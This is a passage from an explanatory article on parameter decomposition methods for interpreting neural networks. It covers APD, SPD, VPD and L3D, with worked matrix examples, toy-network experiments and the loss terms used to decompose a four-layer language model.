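# Scaling parameter decomposition from toy models to language models

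## What parameter decomposition is and what a language model adds

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for taking a trained neural network apart. These methods write the network's weights, the numbers set by training, as a sum of many simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Researchers hope the pieces are the network's own mechanisms, meaning the separate computations it learned, such as the one that produces "blue" after "the sky is". Parameter decomposition is part of mechanistic interpretability, the area of AI research that tries to reverse engineer how networks produce their outputs. Researchers demonstrated the idea on toy networks in 2025 and applied it to a whole small language model in 2026.

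Much of the earlier work studied activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A transcoder, for example, is a sparse substitute for a layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that such a substitute has a different mathematical form from the layer it replaces, which makes it hard to trace the explanation back to the weights and so to know which weights to edit. Individual neurons are not a much better starting point. As Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues concede in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long, and a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated jobs. They proposed looking for mechanisms in the weights as a whole, because training stores what the network learns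 there.

### Rank-one pieces and a worked example

Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a list of activations by a grid of weights (the weight matrix) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result before passing it on. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, and two lists of numbers, v and u, describe it completely. The matrix takes the dot product of the input with v, which is a single number, and outputs u multiplied by that number. Researchers say that the matrix reads from the direction v and writes to the direction u. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A 2×2 matrix, for example, has rank at most 2.

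Here is such a matrix as a sum of three rank-one pieces:

```
| 2  1 |     | 1  0 |     | 0  0 |     | 1  1 |
| 1  2 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | 0  1 |  +  | 1  1 |
```

Each piece on the right reads from and writes to a single direction, which is (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. Given the input (1, −1), the full matrix outputs (1, −1). The (1, 0) piece reads 1 and writes (1, 0), and the (0, 1) piece reads −1 and writes (0, −1). These two add up to the full output. The (1, 1) piece reads 1 − 1 = 0 and writes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the output for this input.

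On the input (1, 0), however, the (1, 1) piece reads 1, and deleting it changes the output from (2, 1) to (1, 0), while the (0, 1) piece has no effect. Whether a piece matters depends on the input, and parameter decomposition makes use of this.

### The four aims

Braun and colleagues started from three aims, drawn from the principle that the shortest adequate description is best. Bushnaq and colleagues list four aims.

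The pieces must sum to the original weights. This is parameter faithfulness, and on its own it settles very little. The same matrix is also the sum of two pieces:

```
| 2  1 |           | 1  1 |           |  1  -1 |
| 1  2 |  =  1.5 × | 1  1 |  +  0.5 × | -1   1 |
```

The singular value decomposition is the standard textbook way to split a matrix, but there are infinitely many others. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) stresses that one cannot tell from the weights alone which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses on real inputs.

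Choosing among the splits requires a further criterion, and the second aim provides part of it by requiring that the network need as few pieces as possible on any given input. On (1, −1), the textbook split needs one piece and the three-piece split needs two. On (1, 0), both need two. The choice therefore depends on which inputs the network receives in practice, which is why the methods train on data.

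The third aim is the strictest. It should be possible to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness. To see why "in any combination" matters, suppose we add a second copy of the (1, 0) piece and its negative to the three-piece split. The sum of the pieces stays the same. On the input (1, −1), deleting both extras doesn't change the output, so a test that only deleted them together would count them as unneeded. But deleting only one makes the output wrong, so under the strict rule both count as needed. This makes the split do worse on the second aim, as it should, because the two extras only cancel each other.

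Last, each piece should be simple. Without this requirement, treating the whole network as a single piece would be a valid decomposition, since every input would need just one piece. Rank-one pieces are simple by construction, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that some still combined two unrelated computations, so they added another penalty to discourage this.

A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of one weight matrix. A mechanism may be larger than one subcomponent. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network's knowledge that the sky is blue, which might span many neurons in several layers and still be one mechanism, unused on every input where the fact is irrelevant. A group of subcomponents that together make up one mechanism is called a component. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped their subcomponents, because they could usually interpret them individually.

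All four aims assume that networks are modular, with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly make this assumption, and they have reasons for it. A piece has no effect when the activations are perpendicular to the direction it reads from, as in the example above, or when a later ReLU zeroes its contribution. But the second aim would not help with a computation that the network runs in full on every input.

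### Why there may be more pieces than the rank

Superposition is the reason to allow a third piece in the 2×2 example, even though two would be enough. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction among its activations, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. For example, the direction (1, 1) overlaps with both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reading one feature then picks up some interference from those that overlap with it. The network can tolerate this if the features are sparse, meaning they are seldom present together. In that case, a nonlinear step can suppress the interference with a modest loss of accuracy, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review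 of the theory, explains.

Suppose a layer receives three separate signals and stores them along those three directions:

```
| 1  0  1 |
| 0  1  1 |
```

This matrix also has rank 2. If we split it into three pieces, one for each column, the network needs only one piece whenever a single signal is on. With two pieces, at least one signal would need both, because the three columns point in three different directions and two pieces can write to only two. Limiting the number of pieces to the rank would blur three mechanisms into two. (Multiplying this matrix by its own transpose gives back the 2×2 example, whose three pieces use the same three directions.) Bushnaq and colleagues therefore allow more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns.

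### Measuring what the network needs

In a 2×2 matrix, it is easy to see which subcomponents are unused. With 10,000 subcomponents, there are 2^10,000 ways to switch them on and off, even before counting partial removal, which is too many to test. The methods therefore train an auxiliary network, called the causal importance network, alongside the subcomponents to predict which ones are needed. It assigns each subcomponent a causal importance from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay as it is, and 0 means that removing it, entirely or in part, should make no difference.

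They then check the predictions by ablation, which means weakening or removing parts of a network to see what happens. An ablation mask is a list of factors, one for each subcomponent, each between that subcomponent's causal importance and 1. For the three-piece split on the input (1, −1), the causal importances are 1, 1 and 0, so the (1, 0) and (0, 1) pieces must have a factor of 1, while the (1, 1) piece may have any factor from 0 to 1. A causal importance of 0.3 would allow any factor from 0.3 to 1. Stochastic ablation draws the factors at random, and adversarial ablation searches for the permitted mask that does the most damage.

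Training seldom makes the subcomponents sum exactly to the original matrix. The difference is the remainder, which the papers write as Δ. If a search had found only the (1, 0) and (0, 1) pieces, the remainder would be the matrix of four ones. Adding the remainder makes the sum exact by definition, so any method that includes one automatically satisfies parameter faithfulness. It then matters how much of the network's behavior depends on the remainder. Bushnaq and colleagues penalize a large remainder and assign it a causal importance of 0, so that the masked network has to work with any fraction of it, including none.

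Deciding whether an output has changed also requires a measure. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The KL divergence measures how far one such set of probabilities, q, is from another, p. It is the sum, over all tokens, of p times the natural logarithm of p/q, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each, a copy that gives them 60% and 40% has a KL divergence of about 0.02, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has about 0.51.

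The usual measure of economy is L0, the average number of subcomponents active per token. A subcomponent normally counts as active if its causal importance is above 0. If the toy matrix received only the inputs (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the three-piece split would have an L0 of 2.

### The parts of a transformer

Language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with a matrix at either end. The embedding matrix turns each token of the text into a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own list, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. Much of this terminology goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

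Each layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions using four matrices. The query and key matrices produce a query and a key at every position. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key determines how much the later position attends to the earlier one. The value matrix extracts the information to move, and the output matrix writes it into the residual stream at the later position. The attention half runs several of these operations in parallel, each called a head. The other half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. One matrix expands the residual stream into a wider layer of neurons, a nonlinear function follows, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original width.

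That makes six matrices per layer. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers, so it has 24 such matrices. They did not decompose the embedding or unembedding.

### What changes with a language model

The biggest loss in moving from toy models to language models is a known answer to check the decomposition against. Whoever builds a toy network usually knows what mechanisms it should contain. One toy model in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) has 100 mechanisms in its first matrix, one for each input feature, so a researcher can check whether the method finds all 100. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that one would first have to accept the philosophical claim that networks of this kind have true mechanisms at all. Researchers have to rely on indirect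 evidence, checking whether the output survives ablation, whether repeated runs find the same pieces, and whether a piece is active on texts that have something in common. A decomposition can do well on any one of these tests and still have the wrong pieces. The method is also harder to tune without a known solution to compare against.

A toy network typically handles one input at a time. The language model of Bushnaq and colleagues handles sequences of up to 512 tokens, and a subcomponent can be necessary at one token but not at the next, so the method has to predict causal importance separately at every position. Positions also interact through attention. Changing a subcomponent of the key matrix at one token can alter a prediction many tokens later, and a query affects the output only through its interaction with keys. Inspecting a single position therefore can't show whether one of these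 subcomponents is needed.

The vocabulary is another difference in kind. The model has 50,277 tokens and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so the embedding matrix alone holds about 38.6 million of the model's 67 million weights. There is also more to find. Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with 9,972 alive subcomponents (those with a mean causal importance above one in a million), while the toy model just mentioned has 100 mechanisms in the relevant matrix.

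### The methods in order

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, with pieces that each took up as much memory as the whole network. In June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these with rank-one subcomponents and random ablation (SPD). In April 2026, the language-model paper by Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which added the search for the most damaging mask. In July, Vigouroux and Sharkey published targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which recovers only the mechanisms behind chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. In August, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced sparse weight decomposition (SWD), which splits each matrix into two factors that are mostly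 zeros and uses no auxiliary network to pick pieces for each input. In September, Cao and colleagues introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which ties each piece to a feature of the activations. Neither SWD nor ASPD pursues all four aims. The SWD factors only approximate the original weights, and Cao and colleagues left out the training terms for matching the weights and for surviving independent ablations because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests.

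## Experiments on toy networks with known mechanisms

Before anyone decomposed a whole language model, researchers tested parameter decomposition on toy networks whose mechanisms they could largely work out in advance. These tests can show that a method recovers the right mechanisms when they exist, but not that a language model contains mechanisms of the same kind. The toy networks also make the task easier because most of their inputs are zeros. In a network with 100 input features, for example, each feature might be present 1% of the time, so an input contains one feature on average. Only a few mechanisms can then matter for any one input, which parameter decomposition assumes is also true of real networks.

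### Full-size components and top-k selection

In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each component contains a matrix of the same shape for every weight matrix in the network, so a component can span several layers.

Braun and colleagues run the network on a batch of inputs and score each component by its attribution, an estimate of how much the output depends on it. They then add up only the k components with the highest attributions, run the network again with that sum as its weights, and adjust the components to bring the new output closer to the original. They set k for the batch as a whole, so one input can use more components than another. Two other training terms push the components to sum to the original weights and to have low rank.

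The attributions are a weak point. There are too many combinations of components to test by removal, so Braun and colleagues estimate each component's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the weights. Suppose two components each contribute 1 to a sum, and the network caps the sum at 1. Shrinking either component slightly leaves the output at 1, so both get an attribution of zero, even though removing both takes the output to 0. When the attributions are wrong, the wrong components enter the top k, and training adjusts those.

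The simplest test network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It compresses five input features into two numbers with a matrix W, then applies the transpose of W and a ReLU to reconstruct all five. When only one feature is present, the network uses only that feature's column of W, so the correct decomposition has five rank-one components, one per column. APD recovered all five, and all 40 in a larger version with ten hidden dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching component, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the larger one. However, the components averaged only 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively. Braun and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage comes from a conflict between matching the output and satisfying the low-rank penalty, which also favors smaller weights.

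A harder network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with 50 neurons, so neurons must take part in several functions. Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some usually go unused. It learned one component for each function, and each used much the same neurons as the original network did for that function. In repeated tests, they then deleted half of the components. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but changed a lot if they didn't.

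The separation wasn't clean, though. Some components also performed part of a second function, so deleting them harmed performance on inputs that required that function. More components were mixed in this way when Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons between two layers. They suspect that top-k selection is partly responsible. It activates a fixed number of components per batch, even if the batch contains fewer features, and the surplus components share work that one could do alone. On a toy network, a researcher can at least choose k to suit the known number of features, which isn't possible for a language model.

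Even on toy networks, APD often needed extensive tuning to reach the right answer. Results on the five-feature network were especially sensitive, and Braun and colleagues had to change how they calculated attributions to get theirs. They had fewer problems with larger toy networks and thought the sensitivity might decrease as networks get larger. In the paper that introduced SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD also had trouble with networks of more than two layers.

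### Random ablation in place of top-k

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) starts from rank-one subcomponents of single matrices, so it needs no penalty for high rank. It also replaces attributions with a very small trained network for each subcomponent. This causal importance network takes only the number that its subcomponent reads from the activations and outputs the causal importance, g.

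At each training step, Bushnaq and colleagues draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and multiply the subcomponent by

```
m = g + (1 − g) × r
```

which lies between g and 1. They train the subcomponents and the causal importance networks together so that the output stays the same under this random weakening. Setting every g to 1 would achieve that trivially, because m would then always be 1. They therefore penalize causal importances above 0, which pushes each one down until random removal starts to harm the output. Since masking the whole network at once gives a noisy training signal, they also train on runs that mask one layer at a time.

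Errors are also easier to correct in SPD than in APD. APD gives a training signal only to the top k components, whereas SPD gives one to almost every subcomponent on every input, even those with a causal importance of 0. Training can therefore recover a subcomponent that was wrongly given that value.

On the two superposition networks, the average cosine similarity rose to 1.000, and the lengths were 99% and 101% of the correct values. The shrinkage disappeared because SPD penalizes the causal importances rather than the size of the weights. A causal importance may still be slightly too low, but a value of 0.95 for a necessary subcomponent only means that the mask can remove up to 5% of it.

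For the five-feature network, Bushnaq and colleagues made 20 subcomponents available, and SPD used five of them and left the rest close to zero. This result is relevant to feature splitting, in which one broad unit breaks into many narrow ones only because a researcher enlarged the dictionary of units. To test for splitting more directly, they inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network. A transcoder with a larger dictionary could keep dividing this operation into narrower cases. SPD found the expected two subcomponents for the 2×2 identity matrix and five for W. Splitting a necessary subcomponent in two would only raise the penalty, because the network would still need both halves. APD failed to find the right pieces in this network. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest also inserting an identity matrix into a language model, so that researchers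 would know the correct answer for at least one mechanism there.

### A disputed answer

The network with 100 functions and 50 neurons has two weight matrices to decompose, an input matrix that feeds the neurons and an output matrix that writes their results to the residual stream. APD and SPD both split the input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, many of which were active together even when only one input was on. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 subcomponents as a single component of rank 50.

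The researchers had considered both answers possible beforehand. They favor the SPD answer because its pieces match the original neurons more closely and don't mix in parts of other functions, and they blame a poorly chosen k for the APD result. Their reasons are good but indirect. This matrix had no agreed answer to check against, so they had to choose between two decompositions of a 50-neuron network much as they would on a language model.

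If SPD's importance penalty is too strong, the output matrix breaks into roughly one subcomponent per function, much as it did under APD. Causal importances well below 1 and larger output errors are signs of this problem. If the penalty is too weak, several subcomponents of the input matrix become active for the same function. Bushnaq and colleagues say that results are far less sensitive to the penalty's coefficient than to k, but they used 0.0001 for the 40-feature superposition network and 0.000005 for a three-layer network. There is therefore little reason to expect a value from the toy experiments to suit a language model.

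That three-layer network computes 102 functions with 51 neurons. SPD recovered a piece for each function, spread over all three layers. But the results for the two-layer and three-layer networks depended on the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. Bushnaq and colleagues could also group subcomponents from different layers more easily because they knew which function each one should serve. They acknowledge that other networks will need an algorithm for this grouping.

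### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a parallel approach called L3D. For each input, L3D picks another input at random and measures how far apart the two outputs are. The gradient of that distance gives the small change in the weights that would most quickly move the first output away from the second. L3D then searches for a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any input.

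In L3D, a subnetwork can cover several matrices and have rank above one. The subnetworks don't have to sum to the original weights, so the method isn't designed for parameter faithfulness. It also keeps a form of top-k selection, using the strongest 10% of subnetwork contributions in each batch.

On the five-feature superposition network, L3D found one subnetwork for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19% on the gradients. The error was only 6.4% on a network in which each of ten inputs affects all ten outputs through five hidden neurons. The subnetworks there use overlapping weights, but Chrisman and colleagues could still recover the coefficients of the trained function accurately (r² = 0.92). In another network, 30 inputs occurred in six groups of five, and L3D found a subnetwork for each group and left two extra subnetworks unused.

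The hardest case was a network with four hidden layers that squares each of five inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but the error rose to 32%. Chrisman and colleagues think this was largely because they used the same 10% setting in every experiment. With only five subnetworks, that setting allows fewer than one per input on average.

Shifting the weights along one subnetwork mostly changed the output associated with it, even in the squaring network, though large shifts began to affect other outputs too. Because L3D relies on gradients, as APD does, it can miss directions that have no effect under small changes but matter when removed completely. SPD instead measures the effect of removing components during training.

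Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on part of a language model, tiny-stories-8M, in an early attempt to take the approach beyond toys. They decomposed one attention block into 100 subnetworks, using 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each, with a reconstruction error of 40%. They then found the texts on which each subnetwork had the most effect. For one subnetwork, these were texts that stopped at "Thank" where the next word was "you". For another, they were texts that stopped at "Once upon". Most of the 100 subnetworks seemed interpretable to them, but they describe the results as primarily qualitative and their ten main examples as cherry-picked. On the toys, they had tested whether shifting the weights along one subnetwork changed only the relevant predictions, but they report no such test here. The trial shows that each subnetwork tends to matter on texts that are similar to each other, which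 is weak evidence that the subnetworks are mechanisms.

### A two-layer transformer that copies a token

The toy networks that Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed have no attention. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to a small transformer that does, and also tried it on two sentences with GPT-2. (Vigouroux and Sharkey likewise tested tPD on toy models as well as on language models.)

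Each input is a sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special marker token appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the marker the first time. For example, if the marker is S and the sequence is D, K, S, R, B, ..., S, the answer is R. The model has two attention layers with one head each, no MLP, and a 16-dimensional residual stream.

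The model needs two steps to solve the task. In the first layer, R attends to the marker S just before it, so R's position now encodes that it follows S. In the second layer, the final S attends to that position and copies the identity of R. Researchers call a head that copies this way an induction head.

Christensen and Smith decomposed the query, key and value matrices of both layers, with 100 subcomponents available for each matrix. They gave the causal importance network an attention layer of its own so that it could take the surrounding tokens into account. The decomposition used 16 subcomponents in all:

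| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they are mainly active |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 1 | The token after the first marker |
| First-layer key | 1 | The first marker |
| First-layer value | 1 | The first marker |
| Second-layer query | 1 | The final marker |
| Second-layer key | 1 | The token after the first marker |
| Second-layer value | 11 | The token after the first marker, about five at a time |

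These are the positions the two-step solution requires. Christensen and Smith also found that the first-layer key subcomponent matches each token to the position immediately after it, which lets R find the S before it. When they removed the position information from R's query, R's attention to S fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

With only the necessary subcomponents left in place, the model's output hardly changed, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001. The attention patterns matched closely in the second layer, where the KL divergence was 0.002, but less well in the first, where it was 0.385. Christensen and Smith scored only the prediction at the final token, so training did not penalize changes to first-layer attention at positions that don't affect the answer, which may explain the gap. The output can therefore stay nearly the same even when attention inside the model changes noticeably.

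They compared SPD's result with a simpler way of reducing the matrices. For the simpler method, they took the singular value decomposition of each matrix and repeatedly removed the smallest remaining piece from whichever matrix could lose it with the least damage to the output, stopping when the damage passed a set limit. SPD matched the model's output with fewer pieces than this method needed. But the comparison is not demanding, because SPD trains its pieces and the simpler method can only delete pieces from a fixed list. A smaller decomposition is also not necessarily the one the model uses.

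Christensen and Smith note that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations. In the superposition networks, researchers know the exact weights that each piece should contain. In the transformer, they know only the algorithm, which specifies which token should attend to which but not how many subcomponents the last value matrix should have. Christensen and Smith explain the 11 subcomponents by noting that the model must distinguish 128 possible tokens at the final position, which takes more than one direction. That is a good reason to expect several subcomponents, but it would explain eight or 15 equally well.

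## The training objective used on a whole language model

Random ablation was enough for many toy networks. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried it on larger networks such as language models, they found problems that the toy networks had not exposed, including permitted masks that still ruined the output. Their response, VPD, keeps SPD's framework and adds two terms to the training objective: a search for the most damaging mask, and a penalty on subcomponents that are active very often. VPD also changes how training predicts causal importance and how many matrices it masks at once.

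### One training step

The language model itself never changes during the decomposition. Training adjusts only the 38,912 subcomponents and the causal importance network. Each step uses a batch of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in all:

1. Run the original model on the batch. Record its predictions and the activations that enter each of the 24 matrices.
2. Feed those activations to the causal importance network, which outputs a causal importance g for every subcomponent at every token.
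3. Build two sets of masks with the formula m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a number from 0 to 1 called the source. One set uses random sources. For the other, a search picks the sources that do the most damage.
4. Run the model with each set of masks. Every token has its own mask, so the weights vary from token to token within a single run.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones.
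6. Add the penalties, then adjust the subcomponents and the causal importance network to reduce the total.

For the remainder, whose causal importance is 0, the factor is simply r.

The total has five terms, with these coefficients:

```
L  =  0.5 × L_adversarial  +  0.5 × L_stochastic
      +  0.0002 × L_importance  +  0.0001 × L_frequency
      +  10,000,000 × L_remainder
```

The terms are:

```
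L_stochastic   =  mean over sequences x of KL( f(x|W), f(x|W'(r)) ), with r random
L_adversarial  =  the same mean, with the r that makes it largest
L_importance   =  (1/N) × Σ_c  s_c
L_frequency    =  (1/N) × Σ_c  s_c × log2(1 + s_c)
L_remainder    =  (1/M) × Σ (W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ)²
```

Here f(x|W) is the model's predictions on x with its original weights, and W'(r) is the masked weights. N is the number of tokens in the batch, and s_c is the sum of g^p for subcomponent c over those tokens, where p is an exponent that changes during training. M is the number of weights in the 24 matrices, and the last sum runs over all of them.

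| Term | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Pieces that cancel each other pass as unneeded |
| Stochastic | Training stalls early, or improves the worst case at the expense of the average one |
| Importance | Every causal importance rises to 1, so the masks remove nothing |
| Frequency | One rank-one piece combines several unrelated computations |
| Remainder | Part of the computation stays in a leftover matrix that nobody has decomposed |

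In theory, the adversarial and stochastic terms should keep useful computation out of the remainder, because the masks can remove the remainder at any token. But neither term works perfectly, and the remainder can have a high rank, so Bushnaq and colleagues also penalize its size directly. They begin with 400 steps that only fit the subcomponents to the original weights. In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, the blogger guydar proposes instead starting the decomposition of some MLPs from copies of the model's own weights with a little noise added, but has not tested this.

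By the end of training, the mean squared entry of the remainder was 0.0000024. Multiplied by its coefficient, this term contributed 24.0 of the total loss of 24.62. The total loss is therefore a poor measure of a decomposition's quality, because all the other terms add up to only about 0.6.

### Pieces that cancel each other

The objective tests removal in any combination because pieces can cancel each other, like the extra pair in the 2×2 example. Suppose two pieces contribute +3 and −3 to one of the model's outputs on some text. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only the second raises it by 3.

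Such pairs become a problem when researchers combine explanations of different texts. Suppose the two pieces cancel on text A, while text B needs the +3 piece but not the other. If a test only removed the two together, the explanation of text A would include neither piece, and the explanation of text B would include the +3 piece. Combining the two explanations would then add the +3 piece to text A without the piece that cancels it, and the output would be off by 3. This can't happen if unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, because adding pieces to a sufficient set then never breaks it. Bushnaq and colleagues insist on this stricter rule because they hope to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model.

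Random masks do reveal a single pair like this. If both causal importances are 0, the output shifts by 3 × (m₁ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The size of this shift averages 1 and exceeds 2.7 in about 1% of draws.

If 100 such pairs feed the same output, their random shifts mostly offset each other, and the total shift is typically about 12. The worst mask keeps every +3 piece and removes every −3 piece, which shifts the output by 300. No practical number of random draws would come close to that. Training on random masks can therefore make the average error small but leave the worst-case error very large. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversarial term, a search could find permitted masks that gave a worse-than-random match to the original output.

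### Searching for the worst mask

The search uses projected gradient ascent. It computes how the error responds to a small change in each source, moves every source in the direction that increases the error, and resets any source that has left the range from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps.

In the single-pair example, the error is the square of the shift, 9 × (r₁ − r₂)². If the sources start at r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.5, the shift is 0.3. The gradient is 1.8 for r₁ and −1.8 for r₂, so with a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the sources to 0.78 and 0.32 and raises the shift to 1.38. The second step would take them to about 1.61 and −0.51, so the reset puts them at 1 and 0. This is the worst mask, with a shift of 3.

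Training can then reduce the error by changing the pieces so that they no longer cancel, or by raising their causal importances. If both importances equal g, the largest possible shift is 3 × (1 − g), so the error disappears completely only when g is 1. But the importance penalty is larger for high causal importances, so it discourages building the matrix from cancelling pairs.

A thorough search on every batch would take too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues keep the sources from one training step to the next and continue the search from where it stopped. Each subcomponent has a separate source for each of the 32,768 token positions in the batch, and the search updates them three times per step. The text changes at every step, which leaves little time to tune a source to any one text.

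They describe this shortcut as efficient but not principled. The sources could get stuck at a mask that no small change makes worse, even though a far more damaging one exists. The adversarial term would then look small and have no effect. To check for this, they evaluate the decomposition with more search steps and fresh sources shared across every sequence in the batch. The KL divergence in this check was 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the training version at the final step.

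Sharing the sources also addresses the opposite problem, a search that is too strict. Because of superposition, pieces the model isn't really using still contribute a little noise. If 1,000 of them each contribute +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3. A search tuned to one text could remove the negative ones and keep the positive ones, for a total of about 5. The pieces would then count as needed, and the explanation would no longer be short. The signs would be different on another text, so a mask that has to work for the whole batch can't separate positive from negative nearly as well.

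This restriction fits how people would use a decomposition. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, someone would remove a fixed set of pieces and expect the model to handle all other text as before. Removing that set would be a serious problem if it disrupted the model's output on thousands of unrelated sentences, but not if it did so on only one.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest looking at the ablations people would realistically perform. They note that the search may also be stricter than necessary because any grouping into components happens after training. If the +3 and −3 pieces belong to the same mechanism, nobody needs to remove them separately, but the search still does. They don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

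### The changing exponent

The importance term should ideally count the active subcomponents. Gradient-based training can't work with a count, though, because a count stays flat and then jumps. The term uses g^p instead, which comes closer to a count as p gets smaller. The value of p also determines whether training prefers a few important subcomponents or many slightly important ones:

| Causal importances at one token | Cost with p = 2 | Cost with p = 0.4 |
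|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two subcomponents at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| Ten subcomponents at 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.98 |

With p = 2, the penalty for spreading the importance evenly over ten subcomponents is ten times smaller than the penalty for concentrating it in one. With p = 0.4, it is about four times larger, so the penalty encourages concentration, as the method requires.

Starting with a low p makes training much harder, however. The likely reason is that g^0.4 gets steeper without limit as g approaches 0, so the penalty pushes hardest on the subcomponents with the lowest importance, before training has worked out what they are for. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore lower p gradually over the 400,000 training steps:

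```
p  =  2 − 1.6 × (step / 400,000)
```

The exponent passes 1, where the preference reverses, at step 250,000. As a result, L0 starts high and keeps falling during training, so its early values are poor predictors of its final value. The size of the importance term is a better early indicator. Christensen and Smith used a lower range in their GPT-2 trial, from 0.9 down to 0.1.

### The frequency penalty

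Even a perfect count of active subcomponents would miss one kind of bad decomposition. Suppose eight pieces read from different directions but write to the same direction u. Their sum is

```
u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ + ... + u v₈ᵀ  =  u (v₁ + v₂ + ... + v₈)ᵀ
```

which is again a rank-one matrix. Training could use this single merged piece in place of the eight. If only one of the eight is ever needed at a time, the importance term is the same either way, because one subcomponent is active in both cases.

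Bushnaq and colleagues point to a toy example of this called ping pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share origin or target neurons, so each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. The importance term doesn't favor the 64 circuits over the eight merged pieces, although each merged piece does eight different jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same fault in some of their own decompositions, where a subcomponent would take part in one computation when its reading was strongly positive and in an unrelated one when it was strongly negative.

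The frequency term penalizes each firing of a subcomponent more heavily the more often that subcomponent fires in the batch. Suppose the merged piece fires 8,000 times, with a causal importance of 1 each time. Each firing then adds log2(8001), or about 12.97, to the penalty, for a total of about 103,700. If training splits it into eight pieces that each fire 1,000 times, a firing adds log2(1001), or about 9.97. The total for the same 8,000 firings is then about 79,700, which is 23% lower.

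Splitting a piece into eight parts lowers the penalty only if the other seven can be removed whenever one is in use, which the ablation terms test. Splitting a piece that does only one job doesn't lower the penalty, because the model would still need every part on all 8,000 occasions.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the logarithm mostly by trial and error, but they also give a theoretical reason for it. Suppose someone writes down a subcomponent's weights with limited precision. Each rounding error does some damage every time the model uses the subcomponent, so keeping the total damage below a fixed limit takes more precision for subcomponents that the model uses more often. For example, if the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, doubling the number of uses requires half a bit more per weight. The length of the description therefore grows with the logarithm of how often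 the model uses the subcomponent. The argument assumes that a small error does the same damage for every subcomponent and every text, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The researchers say they are not confident that this penalty, or any of their other terms, is the best choice.

### Why causal importance depends on the whole sequence

Each of the small causal importance networks in SPD takes input from only one position. Christensen and Smith use the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" to show why this isn't enough for text. The second "bank" is probably more important for what follows "manager", but if the activations are the same at both positions, the network has to give both the same causal importance.

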